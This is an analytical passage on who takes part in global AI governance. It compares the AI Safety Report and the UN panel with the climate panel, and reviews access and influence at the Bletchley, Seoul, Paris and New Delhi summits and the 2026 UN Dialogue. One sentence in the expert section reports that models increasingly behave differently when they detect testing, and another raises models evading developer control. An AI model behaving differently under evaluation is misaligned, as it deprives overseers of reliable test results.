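Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) says that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change inspired the safety report, and Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) describes the UN panel as hoping to do for AI what the climate panel does for global warming. But neither AI report copied the climate panel's most distinctive rule, that after scientists write a long assessment, governments meet to approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Authors attend the meeting and can resist changes that contradict the underlying chapters.

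| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | An elected bureau of scientists, from nominations by governments and observer organisations |
| What governments do with the text | Their nominees comment on drafts | They receive it | They approve the summary line by line |
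| Who settles the wording | The chair | The 40 members | Governments and authors together, for the summary |
| How often it appears | About once a year, with updates | Once a year, with shorter briefs | Every six or seven years, with special reports |

When governments approve a summary line by line, it becomes partly their own. A delegate who has accepted a sentence about sea levels cannot easily dismiss it as one scientist's opinion in the next round of negotiations. France could more easily dismiss findings in the AI report, because although it had supported the project and its minister had praised the result, no French official had agreed to any particular finding.

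Getting governments to approve a summary takes time and sometimes means losing content. In 2014 governments removed figures from a climate summary because some feared the effect on treaty talks. The figures, which grouped countries' emissions by income, stayed in the full report, but far fewer ministers read it. An AI summary would face similar pressure over which countries' companies build the riskiest models. The United States, which would not put its name to the 2026 safety report, could have held up a summary that needed its approval. A six-year cycle would also be too slow to be useful for AI, where developments forced Bengio to add a correction within two months.

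Approval does not guarantee that governments will act on the findings, either. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a climate report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the same report.

Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls the relationship between science and policy "a fragile equilibrium" in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. To keep that balance, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that a council of governments review the panel's annual report and add footnotes without changing the scientists' text. The safety report's rules already allow something close to this. Footnotes would show which government disputes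 which finding, and they are much quicker to write than a sentence governments must agree on. For AI, this looks better than full approval, though a government that adds no footnote has still not promised to do anything.

### Who counts as an expert?

Computer scientists are the largest group on the UN panel. It also has a few members from other fields, such as the British social psychologist Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online, and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. The safety report's senior advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, but its chapters mostly cover what models can do and how to control them.

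The UN panel and the safety report treat company staff differently. The panel includes Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, as Dawn reported, and Guterres said that all members would serve independently of any company. Barral and Tadesse know things about building and using AI systems that professors may not. They may also have to judge evidence about their employers' products, and a rule on stepping aside would matter most in those cases. The safety report lets companies review drafts but lists nobody from a leading developer on its 2026 writing team. This reduces conflicts of interest, although the writers still depend on what companies choose to publish about their models.

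Neither body has seats for people whom AI has harmed. The UN looked for "outstanding expertise in AI and related fields", which a bereaved parent or a worker dismissed by an algorithm would not normally have. Ressa, a journalist targeted by online harassment campaigns, perhaps comes closest. Otherwise such experience enters as evidence, as in one of the panel's 386 references, which is testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by Megan Garcia, whose teenage son died by suicide after long conversations with a companion chatbot. The safety report's civil society reviewers include universities' research centres, think tanks and NASSCOM, an Indian technology trade association, but no trade union or consumer group.

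There is a good case for a small expert group with a narrow technical subject. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and it takes specialists to judge whether a reassuring result is reliable. The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Officials in those countries can get advice at home on jobs or schools, but they have nowhere else to ask whether a model could evade its developer's control. Such a group can also update its work quickly.

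The argument against relying on computer scientists alone is that much of the harm from AI depends on who uses a system and where. The UN panel cites research on Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. In one machine translation for patients, the intravenous antibiotics they had received became "insecticides." A nurse who speaks Tigrinya would notice that error immediately. The panel concludes that evaluators should examine the whole system in use, including its users and surroundings, which computer scientists cannot do by themselves.

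Deciding which risks deserve a chapter is also partly a value judgement. The evidence on bias and privacy had not weakened when the safety report dropped them to give priority to other risks. People who face discrimination from automated systems might well have chosen differently.

Specialists should still write and check the technical chapters, because a popular but mistaken claim about what models can do would mislead every government that relied on it. There is a stronger case for involving a wider group in choosing the questions. The UN panel plans a brief on AI and child safety, and its rules allow it to consult outside experts informally. Before its members start reviewing the research, it could ask parents, teachers and children's helpline staff what they most need to know.

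## Who gets into the room, and who is kept out?

Since 2023, hosts have opened the events around AI summits to many more civil society groups, but the leaders' sessions have stayed mostly closed to them. Company executives have had much better access to those sessions. Admission is the lowest of the four levels of participation, but a group that cannot get in usually struggles to reach the others.

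### Bletchley Park

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, with the UK added, has 121 names: 28 governments, seven international bodies, 40 companies and industry bodies, and 46 under academia and civil society. Matt Clifford's planned four-way split would have given academics and civil society about half the places. They made up 38 per cent of the names, but their share of the people attending may have been different, because an organisation could send more than one person.

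Most of the 46 were research bodies. Seventeen were universities or parts of universities, and Oxford appears three times, once for the university and twice for departments. The list also includes learned societies, think tanks and a large funder, Open Philanthropy. It has a few rights groups, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, but no trade union or consumer organisation.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners protested in an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The signatories included Amnesty International, Consumers International and union confederations representing tens of millions of workers (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They called the summit a "closed door event" and said it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

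The guest list supports the complaint about unions. It also supports the letter's more careful charge that the involvement of civil society was "selective and limited", because some signatories got in. The AI Now Institute and Mozilla signed the letter, and the institute and Mozilla's foundation were on the list. The signatories' objection to the focus on remote risks was largely fair, though one of the four roundtables on risk covered bias, crime, election disruption and global inequality.

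UKTN reported that Clifford gave two reasons for keeping the meeting small, the size of the venue and the wish for a tight focus, and said that only companies "building the most powerful models" would come, so that others could scrutinise them. The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said that a small number of participants "who have already done thinking in this area" would be invited. That test favours specialists in frontier AI and would probably exclude a union with good evidence about workers dismissed by an algorithm.

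However, organisers applied the rule for companies loosely. The 40 industry names include Salesforce, Sony, the chip designer Arm and the trade body techUK, none of which was building the most powerful models. Six of the 40 were not technology companies, and half had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Organisers found room for techUK to represent employers, so lack of space does not explain why there was no union to represent their staff.

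The UK government acknowledged that places at the summit were limited, and it held or supported 24 events beforehand with partners including the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK. Participants raised job losses, bias and disinformation, and ministers attended most of the events. The events gave people outside the summit a way to speak to British ministers, but not to the other 27 governments.

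Civil society groups, universities and companies also organised the AI Fringe, a series of events in London and elsewhere from 30 October to 3 November. It was separate from the summit and open to the public. Some organisations took part in both, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society. The Fringe had a People's Panel of citizens, who reviewed its discussions and the summit's results. They asked for a system of AI governance with citizens at its centre.

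Access narrowed again on the summit's second day. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) describes two sessions that Sunak planned to host. The first, on international priorities for the next five years, was for a small group of governments, the EU and the UN, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. Leading AI companies were to join the second. A few civil society representatives also met leaders that day, but for most of the 46 organisations, the first day's roundtables were the main chance to speak.

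### Seoul

CSIS reports that the Seoul summit followed the same invitation list as Bletchley, but the UK government's list of participants is less than half as long.

| Group | Names at Bletchley | Names at Seoul | New at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments, including hosts | 28 | 20 | None |
| International bodies | 7 | 3 | None |
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 9 | Humane Intelligence, KAIST, Seoul National University |
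| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 | G42, LG AI Research, SK Telecom |

Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that organises public testing of AI systems, was the only new civil society group. KAIST is a South Korean science university, and G42 is a technology company in Abu Dhabi. The Technology Innovation Institute, also from Abu Dhabi, was listed under academia at Bletchley but now appeared among the companies. Eight governments dropped off the list, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Rwanda was the only African country left, and there were none from Latin America.

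The host country's guests were four companies and two universities, with no South Korean campaign group. Six such groups had complained about this the day before the summit in a joint statement, *인공지능의 위험성으로부터 시민의 안전과 인권을 보호하기 위한 견고한 국제규범을 마련할 것을* (2024), published by Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers. The groups said that organisers had not invited critics of the government's AI policy or properly disclosed who would take part. They wanted a forum open to all countries instead of "an elite club of a few developed countries".

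The hosts always meant the Seoul summit to be a smaller follow-up, so they had to leave most people out. But they found places for LG, Naver, Samsung and SK Telecom, and one of those places could have gone to a domestic critic. Some sessions were open to the public, according to *South Korea and Britain host AI summit with safety top of agenda*. CSIS found that the parallel AI Global Forum had mostly the same participants as the summit, so it did little to widen access.

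Companies also joined a higher-level session than civil society did. A select group of companies described their safety measures in the leaders' video session, but the UK government's programme mentions academia and civil society only for the ministers' session the next day.

### Paris

The French organisers promised much broader access. *The AI Action Summit and beyond* forecast that civil society would make up one-third of participants. At a summit of more than 1,000 people, that would mean over 300, far more than the total attendance at Bletchley. Official participants included non-profits such as Creative Commons, the organisation behind the copyright licences of the same name, according to its *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society’s (Possible) Impact* (2025).

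However, many groups had trouble getting in. Five days before the summit opened, Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank on digital policy, wrote that nobody yet knew which groups the organisers would invite or how they could take part. In *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, wrote that tickets were extremely difficult for any civil society organisation to get.

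These accounts do not disprove the one-third figure. Three hundred places could fill quickly if rights groups, charities and think tanks from around the world all applied, and even faster if organisers counted researchers as civil society. But the figure did not show how many of those people would come from outside Europe and North America.

*AI Action Summit: A predictable but important event*, by the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, whose director attended, describes a strong African Union presence but a lack of civil society groups from the Global Majority, especially Latin America. TEDIC quotes Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, which found that most representatives came from Europe and North America. TEDIC also complained that there were few panels on AI's social and ethical effects and that large technology companies dominated them.

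Accounts differ on how far governments mixed with everyone else. The French Foreign Ministry had billed the first day as a mixed forum, but DFRLab reports that governments did not deal directly with any other group that day. The organisers had promised in the official *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* that the leaders' plenary on the second day would include high-level guests from companies and civil society. DFRLab reports that governments met behind closed doors that day.

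Both versions may be partly right. Ministers could speak from the stage at a mixed forum without discussing anything with the audience, and a few prominent civil society figures could sit in the plenary while most participants were kept out. Hickok and colleagues also say that access to the main summit was restricted. The most exclusive event was probably the dinner at the Élysée Palace on the first evening, to which President Emmanuel Macron planned to invite other leaders and "a few leading figures in artificial intelligence".

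### New Delhi

India's summit was the most open, because members of the public could attend. Hickok and colleagues acknowledge that the government also accredited events that other organisations held beforehand and put civil society sessions on the main agenda. MK Dutta, who directs an AI centre at Amity, a private Indian university, defended this approach in The Federal's *Will AI summit deliver outcomes benefiting Global South?* (2026). Dutta argued that bringing everyone together was "in itself a major impact", partly because people with ideas but no money could meet investors.

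In *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*, Davison (2026), a journalist in Delhi, reports that Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN's work, enjoyed meeting young Indians who were using AI to start businesses and social projects. But Davison also reports that an estimated 50,000 people came to the main venue, many of them looking for jobs or funding, and that security queues and traffic made some speakers miss their own panels. Delegates told Davison that some of the best conversations took place at private dinners in nearby hotels, where people from technology, development and civil society were less likely to meet one another.

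Open entry stopped on 19 February, when the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Hickok and colleagues report that civil society could not attend that day. Security for so many leaders would explain a limit on numbers, but not why executives were admitted ahead of civil society. The organisers seem to have made an exception for the richest philanthropists, since Bill Gates was due to give a keynote that day until he cancelled a few hours beforehand.

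The summit's dates kept other people away. Lunar New Year fell on 17 February, the summit's second day, and Ramadan began a day or two later. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office, raised this at the summit. The timing affected officials and executives as well as campaigners, but a large company or ministry can more easily send somebody else. Nelson was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room for the last session of the last day.

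### What the New Delhi agenda count can show

The most detailed evidence about who ran the New Delhi programme comes from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026) presents an analysis of 793 public events on the agenda. Central and state government bodies helped to organise about 40 per cent of them, and companies and industry associations another 35 per cent, which leaves about a quarter for everyone else.

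Organisers usually choose a session's subject and speakers, so the count is a reasonable measure of who shaped the public programme. The gap is also large enough that, even if the foundation misclassified 50 events, governments and companies would still have organised more than two thirds of the total.

The count cannot show who spoke, because a ministry may invite its critics and a company may fill a panel with academics. It gives a ten-person workshop the same weight as the leaders' plenary. The results could also depend on how the foundation treated sessions with several organisers and whether it counted public universities as government bodies. Gupta published the figures on 15 February, the day before the summit opened, so they describe only the planned agenda.

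The remaining 25 per cent could include universities and international organisations, so civil society's share may be smaller. Still, 200 events is far more than Bletchley's entire programme of eight roundtables and a panel discussion. The Indian government can fairly cite that number, though critics can also fairly cite the small share.

Gupta's comparison of the most prestigious sessions may be more revealing. Chief executives had their own roundtable, but union leaders and human rights defenders had no session with similar access to heads of state. Gupta also found that words such as "growth" and "scale" appeared throughout the agenda, while "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level plenaries. The wording is weaker evidence, because a panel with a bland title can still discuss discrimination.

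### The UN Dialogue

Five civil society coalitions reviewed the July 2026 Dialogue in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs for trying to include different groups and called the session "an important start". They complained about visas for travel to Geneva and speaking slots once inside. They did not raise accreditation, which suggests that getting a badge was easier.

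Getting to speak was much harder than attending. The one-hour multistakeholder segment had room for 20 speakers at three minutes each, at an event that drew more than 3,000 people. Other groups could speak in the thematic sessions, but the coalitions found few opportunities for direct exchange with governments. The coalitions asked the UN to tell people clearly when it had put them on the speakers' list, and to announce changes to panels at least two weeks ahead. They also wanted a way to contribute for participants who did not get to speak and people who could not travel.

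The coalitions thought women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented throughout the Dialogue. They gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the gap was or whether it was worse among speakers or the audience. They also asked the UN to reserve more plenary speaking roles for civil society when it allocates places to developing countries. Otherwise, a place could go to a minister or a company founder from Nairobi, which would improve the geographical balance without adding anyone from civil society.

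### Executives at the leaders' table

Companies attended the Dialogue on much the same terms as civil society, but they also had access to leaders elsewhere that summer. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, leaders held a working lunch with technology executives to discuss regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. France had invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, Salesforce and several start-ups. Tanner and colleagues call the move unprecedented and mention no civil society guests at the lunch.

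A good argument for such a meeting is that the leaders of seven rich countries can directly question a chief executive about a model that their own officials may not fully understand. But those executives also want lighter regulation and help building data centres. Nobody at the table had the job of pointing out what the executives left out, so that depended on a leader or an adviser knowing enough to do it.

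The AI for Good Global Commission gives some companies more regular access. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Salesforce's chief executive Marc Benioff and ITU's secretary-general Doreen Bogdan-Martin launched it on 2 July 2026. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Estonia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo, heads of UN agencies, and executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Tanner and colleagues do not list civil society among the groups represented. The commission first met in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the UN Dialogue ended there.

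The commission's stated priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, and companies, unlike campaign groups, have the money, chips and data centres to do that. The commission also has no power to make rules. But several of its members sell the equipment and services that governments would need to buy, and executives who regularly meet presidents about one subject can easily raise others.

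### The dispute over Abeba Birhane's talk

The commission takes its name from AI for Good, an annual summit that ITU runs in Geneva. Alanoca and Okolo report that almost half the speakers in 2025 came from technology companies. They also accuse the event of censoring Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who studies the harms of AI, on AI's social effects.

Birhane says organisers asked shortly before the keynote for the removal of slide material about Gaza and about named technology companies, and that Birhane gave an edited version. Alanoca and Okolo present only the critics' side. A UN agency might reasonably worry about seeming to take sides in a conflict between its members, which could explain the request about Gaza. It would not explain the request to stop naming companies, which is more troubling at an event where companies supply so many of the speakers.

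Birhane had one of the best speaking slots at the summit, a kind most critics of the industry never get. If the account is right, even a keynote speaker could not fully decide what to say. Counting the critics an event admits would not show this restriction.

### Money, visas, notice and language

Groups that cannot afford to travel are kept out even when they are invited. Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance* points out that many civil society organisations have extremely limited resources and calls for dedicated funding. The most expensive hotel rooms reached $6,000 a night during the New Delhi summit, according to Gupta, and a busy summit also raises the price of ordinary rooms. Geneva, which will host the 2027 summit, is one of the world's most expensive cities. Hickok and colleagues expect fewer people from the Global Majority to attend unless somebody makes a special effort to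 bring them.

Travellers from poorer countries are also much more likely to need a visa. The coalitions at the UN Dialogue asked the UN to help participants get visas, especially those from the Global South. The next session will be in New York, so participants will need American visas instead of Swiss ones. A 1947 agreement requires the United States to let in people the UN invites to its headquarters, but disputes over visas still occur.

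Short notice makes it harder to get visas and travel money. Consulates normally have 15 days to decide on a short-stay visa for France or Switzerland. Five days before the Paris summit, Renaissance Numérique wrote that the guest list was still unclear. A group in Brussels could still have taken a train, but a group in Dhaka would probably have missed the summit even if invited that day. Flights booked late also cost more, and a small charity may need months to get travel money from a funder.

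Groups struggle to plan ahead because the summit series has no permanent secretariat and no fixed way of choosing hosts. Hickok and colleagues note that Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only in February 2026, in New Delhi. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will host in 2028, but Hickok and colleagues could find no confirmation. A large company can keep a policy team ready for whichever country comes next, while a charity with two staff usually has to choose one or two meetings a year.

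*The AI Action Summit and beyond* recommends reserved travel grants, earlier invitations, online participation and live translation. Earlier invitations would probably help the most people and would cost hosts almost nothing. Online participation is also cheap, but it works better for listening than for persuading. Somebody in Lagos could have watched a panel in New Delhi online, but could not have joined the private dinners where delegates said the better conversations took place.

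Language is the least documented of these barriers. People who notice that an AI system fails in their own language may not be comfortable arguing in English, and a campaigner who works in a second language is less likely to persuade a minister in an informal conversation. The UN interprets its formal meetings into six official languages, which helps a speaker from Senegal or Peru during a plenary, but interpreters are rarely present for the informal conversations outside it.

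## Does civil society change what is agreed?

In a few cases, civil society has changed what companies and governments agree to, but rarely through the declarations. Its requests often match the final text, usually because governments already wanted the same thing. Requests that would restrict governments or companies, such as bans on certain uses of AI, have mostly failed.

### A test of influence

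A group has influenced an outcome if it asked for something, the final text or action contains it, and it would probably not be there if the group had not asked. Anyone can check the first two conditions by comparing the group's published demands with the governments' published declarations. The third condition, causation, is the hardest to show because nobody can rerun a summit without the group.

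Political scientists who study lobbying call a match between a group's wishes and the result "preference attainment", and they recognise that it can happen through luck. If a children's charity asks for a sentence on child safety and the declaration contains one, the charity may have persuaded the host. But ministers may have promised voters the same thing, or a company may have wanted the sentence because it already sold the necessary filters.

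Governments rarely publish early drafts, which would settle many of these cases. Groups also tend to ask for things they think they can get, which makes them look more successful than they are. But their influence can be underestimated too, because when a campaigner persuades an official to drop a bad paragraph, the final text shows no trace of it.

It is easier to establish what caused a change when the idea behind it is new and has a known author. Safety frameworks are the best example. The companies that had one before the Seoul pledge may have recommended the practice to the hosts, but the idea seems to have started with the non-profit METR.

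### Bletchley Park

The clearest civil society request at Bletchley came in an open letter to Rishi Sunak from unions, rights groups and other campaigners. They wanted governments to deal with harms AI was already causing, such as dismissal by algorithm, and to give the people affected an equal say.

The Bletchley Declaration partly matches the request about existing harms. Governments agreed in the declaration that fairness, bias, privacy and human rights needed attention, and that civil society would have to work with countries and companies on safety. But the letter probably did not cause this. The letter came two days before the summit, when the organisers had already planned a roundtable on such harms. Many of the governments had also endorsed similar principles through the OECD or the G20 in 2019.

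The British government's preparatory events are more likely to have influenced the text, because participants raised similar harms while officials still had time to change it. Their comments may have strengthened a few phrases, but showing this would require a draft from before the events.

The chair's summary matches the letter less closely than the declaration does. The most practical results it records, the testing plan and the support for a scientific report, concern the most capable systems, whose remote risks the signatories thought were getting too much attention. The signatories also did not get the equal say they wanted, as the short guest list for Seoul showed six months later.

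Non-profits that worked on those remote risks did much better. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and Sunak announced the summit the following week. The order of events suggests that safety groups helped to choose the summit's subject, which matters more than getting a phrase into its declaration. But the company heads had also met Sunak that month, so it is hard to separate the non-profit's influence from theirs.

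This difference may explain why CSIS found that many civil society organisations were enthusiastic after Bletchley, while unions and rights groups had called it a missed opportunity. Some groups got much of what they wanted and others got very little, so a single verdict on civil society would be misleading.

### The Paris consultation and its score

Organisers of the Paris summit asked for outside views much more systematically. The consultation ran from September to December 2024 and drew 11,661 citizens and more than 200 experts and organisations. It produced 15 proposed deliverables, meaning specific things the summit could announce.

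Make.org, a French organisation that runs online consultations, asked citizens the question that became the title of its report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024). The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, consulted experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations, according to its *Citizens and Experts Unite*. The French Digital Council, a government advisory body, was also a partner.

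*Consultations ahead of the AI Summit* reports that the organisers worked with the French Presidency and presented the results on 9 December. The results describe a strong demand for robust AI governance. They were therefore public two months before the summit, early enough to affect the declaration and the announcements around it.

After the summit, The Future Society concluded that the organisers had implemented 55 per cent of the recommendations. This cannot be a simple count of the 15 deliverables, because eight would give 53 per cent and nine would give 60. The score must involve partial credit, unequal weights or a different list, such as 11 recommendations out of 20. If it includes partial credit, a summit could score fairly well by making a weak start on many recommendations and completing few.

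The Future Society also helped run the consultation whose effect it was measuring. A high score would make its work look worthwhile, and a low one would support its case for stronger action. The score may still be right, and few people knew the recommendations better. But an outside scorer might have judged partly completed items differently, so it would be useful for two people to score them separately and compare results.

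A bigger problem is that the score doesn't measure whether a recommendation caused the commitment it matches. For example, the signatories in Paris reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue and scientific panel, but governments had already accepted both in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, the month the consultation opened. A recommendation to support the UN's work would therefore have counted as a success even if no official had read it.

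The same problem affects the summit's work on AI in the public interest. The organisers had already chosen that theme when they asked citizens how AI could serve the public good. Thousands answered, and the closing statement announced a platform and incubator for such projects, but this doesn't show that the theme came from their answers. Citizens could still have influenced which projects the platform supported. Evidence of that would be a project proposed in the consultation that French officials had not already discussed.

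One result passes the test fairly well. On the summit's second day, Renaissance Numérique, The Future Society, Wikimedia France and others held an official side event called "Global AI Governance: Empowering Civil Society". Renaissance Numérique (2025) says the event built on the consultation's findings. It would probably have been different without them. However, the event led to a survey of civil society's priorities and did not require governments to agree to anything.

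### What Paris left out

Renaissance Numérique names risk thresholds, corporate accountability and the inclusion of civil society as the three main concerns from the consultation. The closing statement did little to address any of them.

The request for risk thresholds had the best chance of success, because ministers in Seoul had already planned to work on them. It also had support from specialists. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* urged governments to learn from civil nuclear power and aviation, where regulators have long had to decide how much risk to accept. The request still failed. Since civil society could not hold governments to an aim they had announced nine months earlier, it was unlikely to win commitments they had never wanted to make.

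On corporate accountability, the signatories only noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made at earlier summits, without saying which companies had kept them. Companies' safety frameworks were not part of the official business, but according to RUSI, participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on them in hotels around Paris.

In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders welcomed the statement's mention of risks to "information integrity" (the reliability of the information people receive), which was missing from the previous year's declaration. But the group warned that governments had not committed to any concrete measures.

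Civil society could plausibly have influenced this wording, since journalists and rights groups had campaigned on the subject for years. But the Global Digital Compact already had a section on information integrity, so French drafters could have copied the phrase from a text that governments had accepted five months earlier. The campaigners may still have influenced the summit's wording indirectly, by helping to get the phrase into the Compact.

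### Who wrote the Paris declaration?

Only governments and regional bodies signed the declaration, and DFRLab reports that only governments had input into it. However, the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada begins by listing representatives of civil society, companies and universities among the people who gathered in Paris, and then states that "we have identified priorities and launched concrete actions". A reader could easily conclude that everyone on the list had helped to identify the priorities.

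The two accounts are compatible if "input" means wording. The French Presidency was a partner in the consultation, so French officials could have read the results and put some of them into a draft, which only governments then negotiated. In terms of the four levels of participation, civil society was consulted before the Paris declaration but did not help to draft it. No one was required to tell the 200 experts which of their ideas were used or why the others were not.

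The leaked draft that Stuart Russell attacked is rarer evidence, because the text can be compared before and after an intervention. Governments changed nothing in the draft, so criticism in the last days had no visible effect. The December consultation may still have had an effect, since the draft could already have included changes from it.

CSIS links civil society groups' extreme disappointment to the declaration and to the summit's emphasis on speeding up AI. Some of these groups had held side events on loss of human control, while leaders in the main sessions talked mostly about innovation. An organiser could fairly defend the summit's broad agenda by replying that these groups represented one view of AI among many, and that citizens in the consultation were interested in its benefits as well as its risks. But the consultation had also emphasised thresholds and accountability, and this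 defence does not explain why they got so little space in the declaration.

### Submissions to the UN Dialogue

The UN collected views on a larger scale before its Dialogue in July 2026. According to ITU (2026), thematic, regional and online consultations began in January and drew over 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that civil society sent the largest share of submissions and that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

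Tanner and colleagues report that, in the submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries get the computers, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

The ranking probably exaggerates the disagreement. The form let respondents choose up to four priorities from the themes in the General Assembly's resolution, so a group could support both safety and capacity-building. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) supported both and asked the Dialogue to find ways to finance capacity-building in poorer countries. A government that ranked capacity-building first may also have ranked safety second.

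Civil society coalitions made some more demanding requests. In its *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026), the Global South Alliance asked for agreed "red lines", meaning uses of AI that no government or company should allow, and for a shared understanding of how to implement moratoria. The Global Digital Justice Forum wanted the Dialogue to recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle used in climate agreements under which every country must act but richer countries must do more. The forum justified this by the long-term costs that the digital economy has imposed on the Global Majority.

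The submissions do not seem to have changed the agenda. The General Assembly had fixed the Dialogue's subjects, including human rights, transparency and human oversight, months before anyone sent a submission. The UN's organisers grouped these subjects under four headings, which the Dialogue's web page listed as "proposed" while the UN was still inviting comments. The same four appeared in the Geneva programme. Earlier consultations may have helped to shape them.

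Aneja and Gupta criticise the headings for putting opportunities and capacity before safety and human rights. They think this order reflects an assumption that more access to AI is always desirable, and that the Dialogue should also have covered who profits from it and whether it helps development at all. The order is closer to governments' priorities than to those of most other groups. But each heading had its own plenary, so the order mattered less than it would in a declaration with room for only two commitments.

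### The read-out and the co-chairs' summary

The five coalitions behind the civil society read-out, including the three whose requests appear above, published it on 31 July 2026 and used it to say what they wanted in the co-chairs' official summary. The co-chairs had over five weeks to consider these requests before they released the 18-page summary on 8 September.

The most important part of the summary lists four "areas of emerging convergence", where the co-chairs thought participants were moving towards agreement. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies (UN ODET), sets out these areas, and the table compares them with six of the read-out's requests. A request missing from the four areas may still appear elsewhere in the summary as a view some participants expressed.

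| Request in the read-out | Closest match in the four areas of convergence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Help countries to develop and govern AI, as well as to use it | Build "capacity, not access alone" | Present |
| Pay particular attention to AI's effects on children | Protect children from AI-related harms | Present |
| Acknowledge that international human rights law already applies to AI | Consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system | Partly present |
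| Call for bans or moratoria on uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights | None | Absent |
| Cooperate on making companies liable for harm | None | Absent |
| Require environmental and human rights impact assessments | General advice to weigh opportunities against risks | Absent |

The two requests that are fully present, on capacity-building and child protection, had powerful supporters and would almost certainly have been there without the read-out. Governments had ranked capacity-building first, and the UN's scientific panel had found that the divide between countries depends on their capacity to influence AI as well as their access to it. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge when he opened the Dialogue, and G7 leaders had called for a safer digital space for minors three weeks earlier. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built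 a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) finds that child protection stood out among the summary's recurring themes.

Human rights are a harder case. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars published on EJIL: Talk!, examined governments' statements in Geneva. The statement by the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither do the statements by Japan and Türkiye. But the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law.

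Given that division, the co-chairs could have left human rights out of the areas of convergence, and pressure from civil society may have helped to keep them in. But the Assembly had named human rights as a subject for the Dialogue in a resolution that every country accepted, so a summary without them would have looked very odd. The wording, that governments must "consider" human rights, is also weaker than what the coalitions requested, which was a statement that existing law already binds governments.

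The Global Network Initiative read-out gives examples of what the coalitions think governments should ban or suspend, including biometric mass surveillance, social scoring that leads to harmful treatment, and manipulative design. Other examples were unrealistic for this forum. For instance, the coalitions listed AI systems that enable lethal force, but the Assembly had excluded military uses from the Dialogue.

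The coalitions had a good argument for the civilian examples, because the Assembly had already called on countries, in a 2024 resolution, to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The coalitions asked the co-chairs to repeat that position and say which systems it covered. The areas of convergence omit even the general position, so on this subject they are weaker than a text governments had accepted two years earlier.

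The co-chairs can fairly answer that they were reporting on a discussion. If the largest group of countries did not mention human rights in its statement, it would have been false to say that participants were converging on bans. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) says the co-chairs had to deliberate carefully to keep all member states on board. The co-chairs also recorded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. The absence of bans from the list is therefore better evidence that governments would not support them than that the co-chairs ignored what they were sent.

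Like many expert findings, the read-out's request for cooperation on liability was left out of the areas of convergence, despite having scientific support. The coalitions had cited the scientific panel, which questioned whether existing law could hold international companies responsible for harm from their AI products. Aneja and Gupta noticed a similar gap in the discussions, which covered corporate responsibility and government misuse of AI but seldom identified who was responsible for a particular harm. They also found that domestic surveillance was largely missing from the Dialogue.

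### Amnesty's verdict on New Delhi

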